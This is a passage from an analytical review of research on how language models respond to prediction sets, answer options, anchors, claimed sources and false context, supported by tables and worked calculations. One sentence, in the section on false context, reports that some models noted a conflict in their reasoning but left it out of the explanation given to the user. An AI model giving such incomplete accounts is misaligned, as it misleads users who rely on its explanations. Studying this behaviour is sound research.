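Working out the answer first doesn't always stop a model from picking a wrong option. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, gave five models 300 school maths problems with five options each, the last being "Something else". Some wrong options were only 5% away from the true answer. In one version, "Something else" was always correct. Students checked the models' written reasoning by hand.

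| Model | Reasoning correct (%) | Chose "Something else" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.0 | 5.3 |

In at least 63% of cases, GPT-3.5 solved the problem correctly and then gave the wrong final answer. Models often chose the option closest to their own result. Some recalculated repeatedly until they got a number on the list. In a version where "Something else" was correct a fifth of the time, failing to choose it accounted for about 29% of Gemma's incorrect outputs and 14% of Llama 3 8B's.

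GPT-4o had almost no trouble choosing "Something else". It did even better at this than at solving the problems, because a miscalculated result usually isn't on the list either. This is strong evidence against the strict form of the view, at least for maths. It may not extend to biographies, which lack the very clear sign of a problem that a model gets when its result differs from every number on a list.

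More recent models still sometimes take the nearest number. Kim and Jung told models to abstain if no choice was correct. In one of their examples, the answer was the sum of an infinite series, about 1.58198. With the full list, GPT-5-mini chose 1.581, the expected answer. With that option removed, it got the same sum, noted that 1.618 was the closest choice and chose that. The model may have picked the nearest option both times, because 1.581 isn't the correctly rounded value either. This method works well when the right option is listed, and it earns marks on exam questions.

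In their results, models also chose wrong options far more often on questions they had not reliably solved. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 12.8% of the questions it had reliably solved and 14.4% of all questions, which implies a rate of about 49% on the other 50 or so. The same calculation gives about 50% for GPT-5 and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. These are small groups of hard questions, but the gap is large. A model that can't work out the answer has little to go on except the options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes even reasoning models searching for ways to justify the listed choices in theory-of-mind puzzles.

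### Plausible options and long lists in newer models

How bad the options are greatly affects whether models reject them, which wouldn't happen if models only compared options with each other. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. Models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset. When the list kept the question's own wrong options, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

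So these models reject absurd options and accept plausible ones, which supports the milder form of the view. Obedience doesn't easily explain the result, because the models had the same permission to refuse throughout. This is likely to be a problem for prediction sets, because a classifier that misses "dentist" will probably offer "surgeon" or "physician", the kind of wrong options that models tend to accept.

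Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of list length in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They took five questions about the same passage and pooled all the options into one list of about 20, from which the model had to assign an answer to each question. Then they deleted the right answers to two of the five and told the model to write "none" where the answer was missing. For comparison, they asked the same questions separately, with three wrong options each and "none" as either a fourth option or a reply that the instructions allowed. The table shows how often some of the 11 models gave an answer other than "none" when the right one was missing.

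| Model | Short list, "none" as an option (%) | Short list, "none" in the instructions (%) | Pooled list, "none" in the instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.0 | 17.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2 | 30.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.7 | 49.7 | 67.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.0 | 57.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2 | 77.7 | 99.3 |

Every model did worst with the pooled list, and this seems to be because the additional options look plausible. Length alone is probably not the reason. In a separate test with all the right answers present, Eltahir and colleagues filled the pool with unrelated options, and every model did at least as well as on the ordinary short questions. They didn't repeat this test with answers missing. The pooled task also differs in asking for five answers at once.

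Every model also did better when "none" was on the short list than when the instructions merely allowed it. A model that compares the listed items would be expected to do this, since it would compare "none" with the others. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did slightly or clearly better when the instructions allowed "none" instead.

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored well, but with the pooled list it also declined 20% of the questions that had an answer, while Qwen3-32B declined none. Gemini also answered unanswerable questions more often when the material was harder, reaching 38% on graduate-level science questions and 54% on medical questions with images. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, so these rates may be higher than in normal use, but Liu and colleagues' prompts for prediction sets also ruled out written reasoning.

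*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models that answer questions about videos. Removing the right answer barely lowered their confidence, and they gave "none of the above" far less probability than the most plausible wrong option.

### The right label is still in the prompt

All these tests remove the right answer from the options, but the prompts with prediction sets keep it. Liu and colleagues list all ten occupations before the biography, so "dentist" is still an option when the set is "surgeon, physician". A model that picked the best of the ten would answer "dentist".

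This view can therefore explain high adoption only if the model treats the prediction set as the whole list of options, and it doesn't explain why a model would do that. The model might take the set as an instruction, or trust it as evidence. The set might also influence the model more because it comes after the biography, just before the answer. About 61% of the basic biography sets had only one label, so the model had nothing to compare within them.

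Choosing an answer outside a prediction set should also be easier than saying "none of the above", since the model only has to give an ordinary answer from the full list. Failure rates on tests that leave out the correct answer are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will stay inside a set that omits it. GPT-4o-mini still chose from the set for at least 85% of the men's biographies whose basic set omitted the correct occupation. Some of those biographies probably misled both the classifier and the model, in which case a label in the set may have been the model's top choice among all ten.

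Researchers could test which list the model is choosing from by repeating the ten occupations after the prediction set, so that the model reads the full list last. This adds no evidence about the person, so a model that weighs the set as evidence should answer as before. If adoption fell sharply, the model had probably been picking the best label from whichever list it saw last.

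## The view that models are anchored by the suggestion or trust its source

All ten occupations are in the prompt, so something must make models favour the shorter list over the full one. One possibility is anchoring, in which a label becomes a more likely answer merely by appearing in the prompt. Another is source trust, in which the effect depends on who supposedly supplied the label.

Labels drawn at random could help distinguish anchoring from trust in the source. For example, the prompt for a dentist's biography could add "painter, journalist" and explain that a computer drew these labels at random. A model that ignored such sets would choose one of the two labels about 17% of the time, the rate expected from blind guessing. A clearly higher rate would suggest anchoring. If the model ignored the random labels but followed the same ones when the prompt credited them to a panel of recruiters,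 that would suggest trust in the source.

Liu and colleagues compare their sets with no set, not with a random one, and their photograph prompt doesn't include the source of the shorter list. The evidence for anchoring and for trust in the source therefore comes from other tasks.

### Numbers that pull estimates

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from an online forecasting game, such as the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on Sunday. Every prompt had a first hint, usually a useful fact (last Sunday it was 68°F). A second hint was either low or high, and each model answered each version 30 times. The questions fell into three groups:

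- **Facts (42 questions):** the second hint was a fact, such as last week's lowest or highest price for a share.
- **Predictions (12 questions):** the second hint was someone's forecast, such as "Tom from PTF's prediction: 60°F" or Sally's prediction of 76°F.
- **Irrelevant first hint (8 questions):** the first hint had little to do with the question, though the second could still be useful.

If answers shift toward the second hint, they should be higher when that hint is high than when it is low. In the first two groups, Lou and Sun count only 11 exceptions among 162 comparisons, nine from GPT-3.5, though their tables seem to show 14, ten from GPT-3.5. They conclude that the hints influenced the stronger models more consistently. The third group showed no consistent pattern.

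A model can move towards the hints consistently but only slightly. With only the first hint, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave almost exactly the same number all 30 times in 78 of 108 cases, so even a small shift is easy to detect. GPT-3.5's answers varied much more, so its average could land on the wrong side by chance. On one question where the two hints were 28 apart, the average answers differed in the expected direction by 3.8 for GPT-4o, 7.3 for GPT-4 and 22.5 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also moved further towards the hints than GPT-4 on 29 of the 42 questions with factual hints.

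Lou and Sun measure the size of the anchoring effect with the anchoring index, which is the difference between the median answers given after two different hints, divided by the difference between the hints. GPT-4 averaged 0.45, while people averaged 0.61 in an earlier study with the same questions.

The predictions had a much stronger effect than the facts. Based on the average answers in the tables, GPT-4 moved about 88% of the distance between the two hints when they were predictions and about 25% when they were facts. Lou and Sun attribute this to the models' deference to experts, but the hint doesn't describe Tom as an expert. A forecast of Sunday's temperature is also more direct evidence of that temperature than last week's low is of next week's share price. Few of the hints in the study are arbitrary, so most of the movement could be a reasonable response to information.

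Stronger evidence comes from four remedies that Lou and Sun tried on the questions with predictions. They asked models to reason step by step, state principles first, reflect on the answer, or ignore the hint, and none of these worked reliably. When told to ignore the hint, GPT-4o still gave Ottawa temperatures that differed by 15.6 degrees on average, out of a possible 16. Obedience can't easily explain this, since an obedient model would have ignored the hint.

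Putting both predictions in the same prompt reduced anchoring when they lay on either side of the model's original answer. GPT-4's average for Ottawa was then 68.5, close to the 68 it gave without them, although 68 is also halfway between the two predictions, 60 and 76. If labels work the same way, a set with one label should influence the model more than a set with several, and most of the basic biography sets have only one.

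In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, management decisions with and without an irrelevant number as an anchor. All seven models' answers shifted towards the number, by 16% of the answer scale on average. There were only five such decisions, but the effect was statistically significant.

More reasoning didn't weaken the pull, though none of the models reasoned for more than a few thousand tokens on average. An instruction to repeat every number before answering reduced it by only 1.5 percentage points of the scale, which was not quite statistically significant. So letting models reason about a prediction set might help them notice a wrong label without removing the pull of seeing it.

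Recent models are therefore open to some anchoring. But an occupation label, unlike a numerical estimate, can't shift partway toward the suggestion, so weak anchoring changes the label only if the model was already close to undecided. This fits a finding by Owusu and Feldman, cited in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), that models could resist an anchor when they were confident, even if wrong, and were susceptible when unsure, even if accurate.

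Measuring probabilities instead of final answers would detect an influence too weak to change the answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) did this for numerical anchors in six open models and found that the probabilities mostly shifted towards the anchor, though the size of the shift varied widely between models. The same method would work for occupations.

### The same answer from different sources

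*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) comes closest to testing a random prediction set. Four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, answered yes-or-no questions after being told that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The group's answer was right half the time, so it carried no information. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had given it.

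| Questions | Nine experts (%) | Nine language models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0 | 15.5 |
| Moral judgement | 63.9 | 38.7 |

Groups of friends had about the same influence as groups of language models.

On reading comprehension, the models were wrong about 11% of the time without any hint. A hint attributed to nine language models raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points, and one attributed to nine experts raised it by about 25. By this rough estimate, anchoring can account for at most about 5 of the 25 points, and the other 20 or so depended on the word "experts".

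However, the models weren't told that the hints were worthless. If nine experts really had agreed, that would be strong evidence, and following them would often be sensible. The experiment shows that a hint's source affects the models' answers, but not that models rely too much on experts.

A single expert also had more influence than a single language model. When the two suggested different answers to a reading comprehension question and the model being tested changed its original answer, it switched to the expert's answer 91% of the time. When a friend replaced the expert, it switched to the friend's answer only 40% of the time.

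Naming a source can also weaken a suggestion's effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection*, gave GPT-4 Turbo multiple-choice questions on English grammar and Chinese law. The prompt suggested either the right option or a random one, sometimes with the words "answer is" and sometimes as the opinion of a teacher, classmate, judge or lawyer. The table shows how much more accurate, in percentage points, the model's final answers were with right suggestions than with random ones. A larger difference means the model followed the suggestions more.

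| How the prompt presented the option | Grammar | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Without "answer is" and without a source | 3.5 | 19.9 |
| With "answer is", no source | 10.2 | 42.5 |
| Teacher (grammar) or judge (law) | 3.9 | 28.1 |
| Classmate (grammar) or lawyer (law) | 3.1 | 13.7 |

The bare statement had the most influence on both subjects, perhaps because it reads like an answer key, whereas "my classmate thinks the answer is C" is clearly an opinion. Anchoring alone can't explain the difference, because the same option appears each time.

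The more authoritative source had more influence on GPT-4 Turbo, by less than a point for grammar and more than 14 points for law. Without help, the model answered 91.6% of the grammar questions correctly and 33.6% of the law questions, so relying on help made more sense for law. Llama 3 8B was much more sensitive to authority. On one set of grammar questions, the difference was 32 points for a teacher and 3 for a classmate.

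Smaller demonstrations are hard to interpret without such comparisons. *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) asked a model how many jellybeans were in a hidden jar, mentioned that a friend had guessed 750, and offered 50, 200, 800 and 1,200 as possible answers. The model chose 800. The friend's guess was the only evidence it had, since it couldn't see the jar.

### Trust in algorithms and in people

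A prediction set comes from an algorithm, so trust in its source would make models rely on it more only if they trust algorithms. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that whether models trust algorithms depends on how one asks. In mid-2024, they had eight models rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

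The same models then saw ten past predictions each from a human expert and an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, so the better choice was usually easy to identify. This time the models favoured the algorithm, often even when the human had the better record.

Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The percentages below are estimates for a typical task, calculated from their regressions.

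| Models | Bet on the algorithm when it was better (%) | Bet on the human when the human was better (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller model of each family | 78 | 31 |
| 2024, larger model of each family | 97 | 68 |
| 2026, smaller model of each family | 98 | 93 |
| 2026, larger model of each family | over 99 | 96 |

The larger models were better at backing the stronger predictor in both years. By 2026 the preference for algorithms in the bets had shrunk to just short of significance. The ratings had also changed, with an average gap close to zero, but every model rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse.

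These results make it hard to predict how describing a set as "from a classifier" would affect a model's use of it. They also suggest that a record of past cases with feedback would convey the set's reliability better. People in Cresswell and colleagues' trials learned how good the sets were from practice cases with feedback, and recent models seem able to use a similar record when the prompt contains one.

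In another experiment, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025, *Human aversion?*) measured how much weight GPT-4 gave to each of two forecasters. GPT-4 saw how accurate each had been in the previous round, then combined their numerical forecasts. A forecast's weight was 100 if GPT-4 adopted it exactly and 0 if GPT-4 adopted the other one.

A forecaster described as human lost about 1.5 points relative to one of unknown identity when both forecasters made large errors, and 1.2 points when both made small ones. Describing the forecaster as a machine-learning model made no significant difference. The largest loss was 2.5 points, for a forecaster described as human that had the larger errors and came second in the prompt.

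Feng and colleagues call this a systematic discounting of human advice, but the effect is small. In the large-error experiment, being about five units further off in the previous round reduced a forecaster's weight as much as being human did. GPT-4 rated its trust in humans and machines about the same in that experiment, even though it gave human advice less weight. A model's stated trust in a classifier is therefore a poor guide to how closely it will follow the classifier's sets.

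### What a label such as "90% confidence" should do

A label such as "from a classifier with 90% confidence" gives both a source and a confidence level. If models are purely anchored by the suggestion, neither should matter, and the set "surgeon, physician" should influence the answer just as much at a stated confidence of 50%. If models trust the source, attributing the set to a panel of doctors should change how often they adopt it, even if the stated confidence stays at 90%. A model that used the set as evidence would respond mainly to the stated confidence and use the source only to judge whether that number was believable.

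No one appears to have varied either part for prediction sets, but one experiment varied the number for single answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then presented the answer of another language model, which didn't really exist, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. If a model gives its own answer probability *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, Bayes' rule gives its answer a new probability of

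*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

A model that was 80% sure should still be 63% sure after an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, so it should keep its answer. An adviser with 50% accuracy shouldn't change the model's confidence, so any shift toward that adviser's answer would look like anchoring.

The stated accuracy did affect the models' confidence, which pure anchoring doesn't predict. But the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed with them. If this carries over to prediction sets, models will be most likely to over-rely on a set when it leaves out the answer they would have given without it.

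Models were also less likely to change their earlier answers when they could see them. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer and 13.1% when the prompt showed it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the prompt already contains the prediction set when the model first answers, so the model has no earlier answer to keep. Asking for an answer before showing the set might therefore lower adoption of the set, whether or not the model should follow it.

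## Whether reliance grows with capability

Liu and colleagues say twice that stronger models rely on prediction sets more. In one appendix, they write that heavy reliance was "more prominent when using more capable LLMs" in their early experiments. In another, they observe that models, "especially the more capable ones", frequently keep their answers inside the set. They don't name the models in those experiments or give any figures. Their tables of adoption rates include only one model per task.

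If reliance does grow with capability, that would be hard to reconcile with sound use of evidence, which would lead better models to follow the same prediction sets less.

### Two models on the same biographies

Liu and colleagues compared two models on only one task, the biographies. With marginal sets, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 79.0% to 80.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama, the weaker model, also gained more from each of the other four kinds of set. Both models gained least from the method with the longest sets, which averaged 2.5 labels and added less than four percentage points for Llama and less than half a point for GPT-4o-mini.

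These figures give a lower bound on reliance. Accuracy can't rise by 8.5 points unless at least 8.5% of the answers change, so the marginal sets changed at least that share of Llama's answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the lower bound is only 1.7%. The true shares could be much higher, because changes from right to wrong cancel changes from wrong to right, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. The published accuracies give no evidence that GPT-4o-mini changed more of its answers than Llama did, but they don't rule it out.

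Llama also had more room to improve by using the sets. The classifier's top label was right 78.9% of the time, which is 11 points above Llama's accuracy alone and level with GPT-4o-mini's. It was therefore sensible for Llama to rely on the sets more heavily.

Two models from different companies can't establish a trend. Liu and colleagues also call the Llama model by the name of its base version, which Meta didn't tune to follow instructions, so tuning could explain the difference as easily as capability.

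### How adoption can rise while reliance falls

Suppose two models see the same prediction sets for 100 biographies. The stronger model's unaided answer is in the set more often, because that answer is usually correct and the set usually contains the correct answer.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided answer already in the set | 70 | 90 |
| Unaided answer outside the set | 30 | 10 |
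| Of those, answers that move into the set | 15 | 4 |
| Adoption rate | 85% | 94% |

The stronger model had the higher adoption rate, but the set changed only four of its answers, compared with 15 of the weaker model's. When the set disagreed with its own answer, the stronger model changed its answer 40% of the time, compared with 50% for the weaker model.

More generally, let *b* be the share of unaided answers that are already in the set, and *s* the share of the rest that move into it. If answers that start in the set stay there,

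adoption rate = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *s*

GPT-4o-mini's adoption rate with marginal sets was about 97%. If its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, *b* would be about 73% and *s* would be 88%. But if the model and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes and *b* is 95%, *s* is only about 36%. The same adoption rate therefore fits both a model that nearly always defers to the set and one that usually doesn't.

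The formula also shows how much of the remark about capable models the baseline could explain. With unrelated mistakes, *b* would be about 63% for Llama, so GPT-4o-mini's adoption rate would be nine points higher even if both models ignored the sets. If both followed the sets closely, with *s* at 88%, the difference would be only about one point. Liu and colleagues don't say how large a difference they saw in their early experiments. It may have been larger than that, in which case the baseline wouldn't be the whole explanation.

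Weaker models probably also give more invalid answers, so a model that only got better at copying labels correctly would appear to rely on the sets more.

### How much a list of options adds to a model's score

Much more evidence on capability comes from multiple-choice tests. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks to find out how much of a test score comes from the options. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 3B to OpenAI's o3, and the questions from school maths to graduate-level science. They used these formats:

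- **Options only:** the model sees the options without the question and reasons about them.
- **Options first:** the model sees the question and the options, then reasons.
- **No options:** the model reasons and writes its own answer.
- **Options last:** the model reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and replies with a single letter.

Some versions also included a "none of the above" option. Reasoning models can't immediately answer with a single letter, so in the last format they could reason again after seeing the options.

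Raman and colleagues call the extra accuracy that a model gets from the options exploitation. With *k* options,

exploitation = (accuracy with options − 1/*k*) − accuracy without options × (*k* − 1)/*k*

For a model that gets 90% with four options and 60% without them, this is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.20. If the model knew the answers to 60% of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest, it would get a quarter of the remaining 40% right and score 70%. Its actual score with options is 20 points higher.

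Every model above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options first than with no options. This finding can't include o3, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, because o3 scored 77.3% without options and so could gain less than 23 points. Smaller models generally gained less. On this evidence, larger models gain more from a list of options.

Among reasoning models, however, size didn't predict exploitation, and the three highest scores came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly a product of the formula. A model that answers every question with options can't have an exploitation score above

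(1 − accuracy without options) × (*k* − 1)/*k*

which is 0.30 in the example above and 0.17 for o3. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so the larger ones could improve mainly on the version without options, and that improvement lowers their exploitation score. A very strong model will look as if it barely uses the options, whatever it does with them.

Models used the options in several ways. One was to work out an answer and pick the nearest option. This accounted for about 23% of the questions that reasoning models answered correctly only with options, but over 80% for Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Models could also sometimes identify the correct answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model, and Qwen3 32B beat random guessing by 13 points.

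Results differed greatly depending on whether models reasoned before or after seeing the options. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores are a good guide to performance without options only if models finish reasoning before they see the options. If the same holds for prediction sets, letting a model reason about the biography before it sees the set would reduce the set's influence, though a reasoning model could still reconsider afterwards.

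### Whether using options well is over-reliance

The options in an ordinary multiple-choice question always include the right answer, so they are in effect a prediction set with 100% coverage. A model that ignored them would lose useful information. For example, someone given an equation and four possible solutions can test each one, which is often quicker and less prone to error than solving the equation. Raman and colleagues object to models exploiting the options because it makes test scores a poor guide to real use, where people rarely supply a list of options. Their objection doesn't imply that the models use the options badly.

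Exploitation becomes over-reliance if a model treats a list with 90% coverage as if it had 100%. The versions with "none of the above" test something close to this. The phrase replaced the right option in one of every *k* questions and a wrong option in the rest. Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower in this format than with ordinary options first.

That may understate the problem. With four options, only a quarter of the questions lacked the right answer. If the scores cover all the questions and the whole loss fell on that quarter, a 15-point drop overall would mean a 60-point drop on those questions. But the two formats also differ in whether the model reasons before seeing the options, so the missing answers may not explain the whole drop.

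Smaller reasoning models lost more. Raman and colleagues take this to mean that larger models can exploit the options even when the right one is missing. It could equally mean that larger models are better at detecting that it is missing. Their figures on how often models chose "none of the above" help decide between these readings. In the table below, the last column is the difference between the previous two columns, so a model that chose "none of the above" regardless of the question would score zero.

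| Model | Chose "none" when the right option was missing (%) | Chose "none" when it was there (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 60 | 8 | 52 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 58 | 6 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 10 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26 | 19 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 23 | 4 |

The larger Llama model chose the phrase more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, so it must have been better at judging the options. The DeepSeek models improved in the same way between 7B and 32B, but comparing all three DeepSeek models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 70B version is built on Llama and the other two on Qwen. The Gemma models didn't improve. Even the best model in the table accepted a wrong option on about 40% of the questions that had no right one.

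### False context and model size

Researchers have also put false statements in prompts and compared models of different sizes, with conflicting results. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded models are, summarises the earlier ConflictBank study, which tested models on claims from a set of 533,000 claim–evidence pairs. In ConflictBank, larger models were more susceptible to conflicting information than smaller models of the same family. They also favoured whichever evidence came later, which may matter here because a prediction set usually comes after the biography.

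Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that larger models were less affected by false statements in the prompt but more prone to copying random words from it. They measured how much text placed before a question raised a model's score for a wrong answer, using seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", raised the score by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word, such as "Calculator", raised its own score by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. Pythia, another model family, showed the same trends.

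These scores are on a logarithmic scale, which makes the growth in copying look smaller than it is. Allowing for the change in the right answer's score as well, the random word became about twice as likely relative to the right answer in the smallest model and almost nine times as likely in the largest. (It was still very unlikely to win, since "Calculator" is a poor candidate for a capital city.)

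A prediction set that omits the right label resembles both kinds of context. It amounts to a false claim about the person, which larger models should resist better, and it repeats certain words, which larger models might copy more. The copying effect is probably weaker than in Kukreja and colleagues' tests, because the prompt already lists all ten occupations and the set only repeats some of them. The models are also old and have no instruction tuning.

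In a newer paper, *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from size. They gave models several worked examples of a pseudoscientific rule, followed by a question to which the real rule gives a different answer. The wording hinted that the false rule didn't apply, for instance by presenting it as someone's personal theory. Among the Qwen3 base models' answers that matched one of the two rules, the share that matched the real one fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. Over the same range, accuracy on a separate test of learning from valid examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%.

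The larger models were much better at picking up a rule but no better at rejecting a false one. Li and colleagues describe the 3.5-point fall in the second figure as inverse scaling, but it could be chance. The test has 3,500 questions, made from 700 rules with five versions each. If a model tends to treat all five versions alike, the result is about as precise as one from 700 separate questions.

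It's also debatable whether following the examples is always a mistake, since people who put several worked examples in a prompt usually want the next one done the same way. Removing the examples raised the use of the real rule by 30 points on average, while removing the statement of the false rule raised it by less than eight. The models may have treated the examples as a description of the task, but a prediction set has no such pattern to continue.

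Li and colleagues' results for leading models vary far more than those for different sizes of Qwen3:

| Model | Used the real rule (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6 |

Gemini also stood out in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which tested models on contexts that contradict what they learned in training. GPT and Claude kept to what they had learned most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. Still, models followed the context in most cases on every dataset except one, whose false claims were blatant. They followed it most often, and pointed out conflicts least often, in psychology, where the false claims were highly plausible. Gemini and two open-weight models frequently noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation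 they gave the user.

A fair comparison of model sizes has to account for differences in the models' knowledge. *MisleadQA* (2026) does this by counting only questions that a model answers correctly without context. False context led the six models to a particular wrong answer 75% of the time. True context that didn't apply to the question did so 29% of the time on average, but the rate was 73% for OLMo-2-13B and between 16% and 26% for the other five. Even when OLMo had classified the context as inapplicable in a separate test, it gave the wrong answer 62% of the time.

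That filter makes models more comparable, but not completely. A strong model's filtered set will include some hard questions that a weak model gets wrong, and the strong model may be less confident in its answers to them. If so, it could follow false context more often overall, even if it does so less often on every question that both models answer correctly.

Prediction sets name possible answers without giving reasons, and naming a wrong answer this way seems to mislead models effectively. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), a sentence that named a wrong option steered models more than one that gave evidence for the same option. All three models tested were susceptible, including gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model.

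### Why the same set can help a weak model and harm a strong one

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested 12 models from four families on eight kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and genetics. Each model solved each problem alone, judged whether a proposed answer was right, and solved the problem again after a user or a software tool had proposed that answer. These were separate trials, so a model's judgement of the answer couldn't influence its solution.

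Let *G* be a model's unaided accuracy, *P*⁺ its accuracy when the proposed answer is right, and *P*⁻ its accuracy when the proposed answer is wrong. If the source is right with probability *r*, accuracy with the source is *rP*⁺ + (1 − *r*)*P*⁻. This is higher than *G* only if

*r* > (*G* − *P*⁻) / (*P*⁺ − *P*⁻)

provided that right proposals help more than wrong ones. The formula works for prediction sets as well, with *r* as the coverage. Here it is with invented figures:

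| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 50% | 95% |
| Accuracy when the set contains the right label | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy when the set omits it | 10% | 40% |
| Coverage needed for the set to help | 50% | 93% |

Sets with 90% coverage would raise the weaker model's accuracy from 50% to 82% and lower the stronger model's from 95% to about 93%. The stronger model is misled much less often by sets that omit the correct answer, but its accuracy still falls because it would have got nearly all of those cases right without a set.

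Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence could help weaker models and harm stronger ones. But the number of parameters didn't determine how a model used evidence. Models of the same size used it differently on the same kind of problem, and most of the variation came from particular combinations of model and problem. A trend found in biographies might therefore not hold for emotions in speech.

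They also measured how much weight models gave their own initial view. Bayes' rule gives it a weight of one, but on arithmetic problems the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a model favours its own by 99 to 1, and a source that is right 90% of the time proposes the other. Under Bayes' rule, the source's proposal divides the model's odds by nine, so the model still favours its own answer by 11 to 1. With a weight of 0.4, the model's initial odds shrink to 99^0.4, or about 6 to 1, and dividing them by nine makes the model switch.

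A strong model that discounts its own answers like this loses more correct ones than a weak model does, because it starts with more. The discounting could also let over-reliance persist in models with extensive knowledge. If the discount stayed the same as models improved, they would still give up correct answers in which they had high confidence.

A model that can recognise a bad suggestion may still use it. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still used it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. Longer reasoning reduced this in the one model that used its own checks. A more capable model could therefore be better at spotting prediction sets that omit the right label but still choose from them.

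### Right sets, wrong sets and telling them apart

Whether reliance grows with capability depends on two rates, both measured when the model's unaided answer lies outside the prediction set. The first is how often the model switches to an answer in the set when the set contains the right label, and the second is how often it does so when the set omits that label. A model that is better at judging when to trust the set would switch more often in the first case and less often in the second, so its total number of switches could rise or fall.

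Stronger models seem to make better use of a correct list or example. Two findings support this. Models above 50 billion parameters gain a lot from options, and the Qwen3 models improve on valid examples.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models rely more on wrong information in the prompt. ConflictBank found larger models more susceptible to it, and Qwen3's resistance to false rules stayed about the same or fell slightly as model size increased. But larger Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models resisted false statements better, and larger Llama and DeepSeek models more often detected that no option was right. In Bo and colleagues' betting experiment, larger models were also better at betting on the stronger predictor. Among current models, differences between developers appear larger than any effect of size, which suggests that training matters more.

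Even if stronger models followed wrong sets as often as weaker ones, they would lose more correct answers. Suppose ten sets in 100 omit the right label, and that without the sets a weak model would get three of those ten cases right and a strong model seven. If each abandons 80% of those correct answers, the weak model loses 2.4 and the strong one 5.6. Someone looking only at errors could wrongly conclude that the strong model was more deferential, when the difference came from its having more correct answers to lose.

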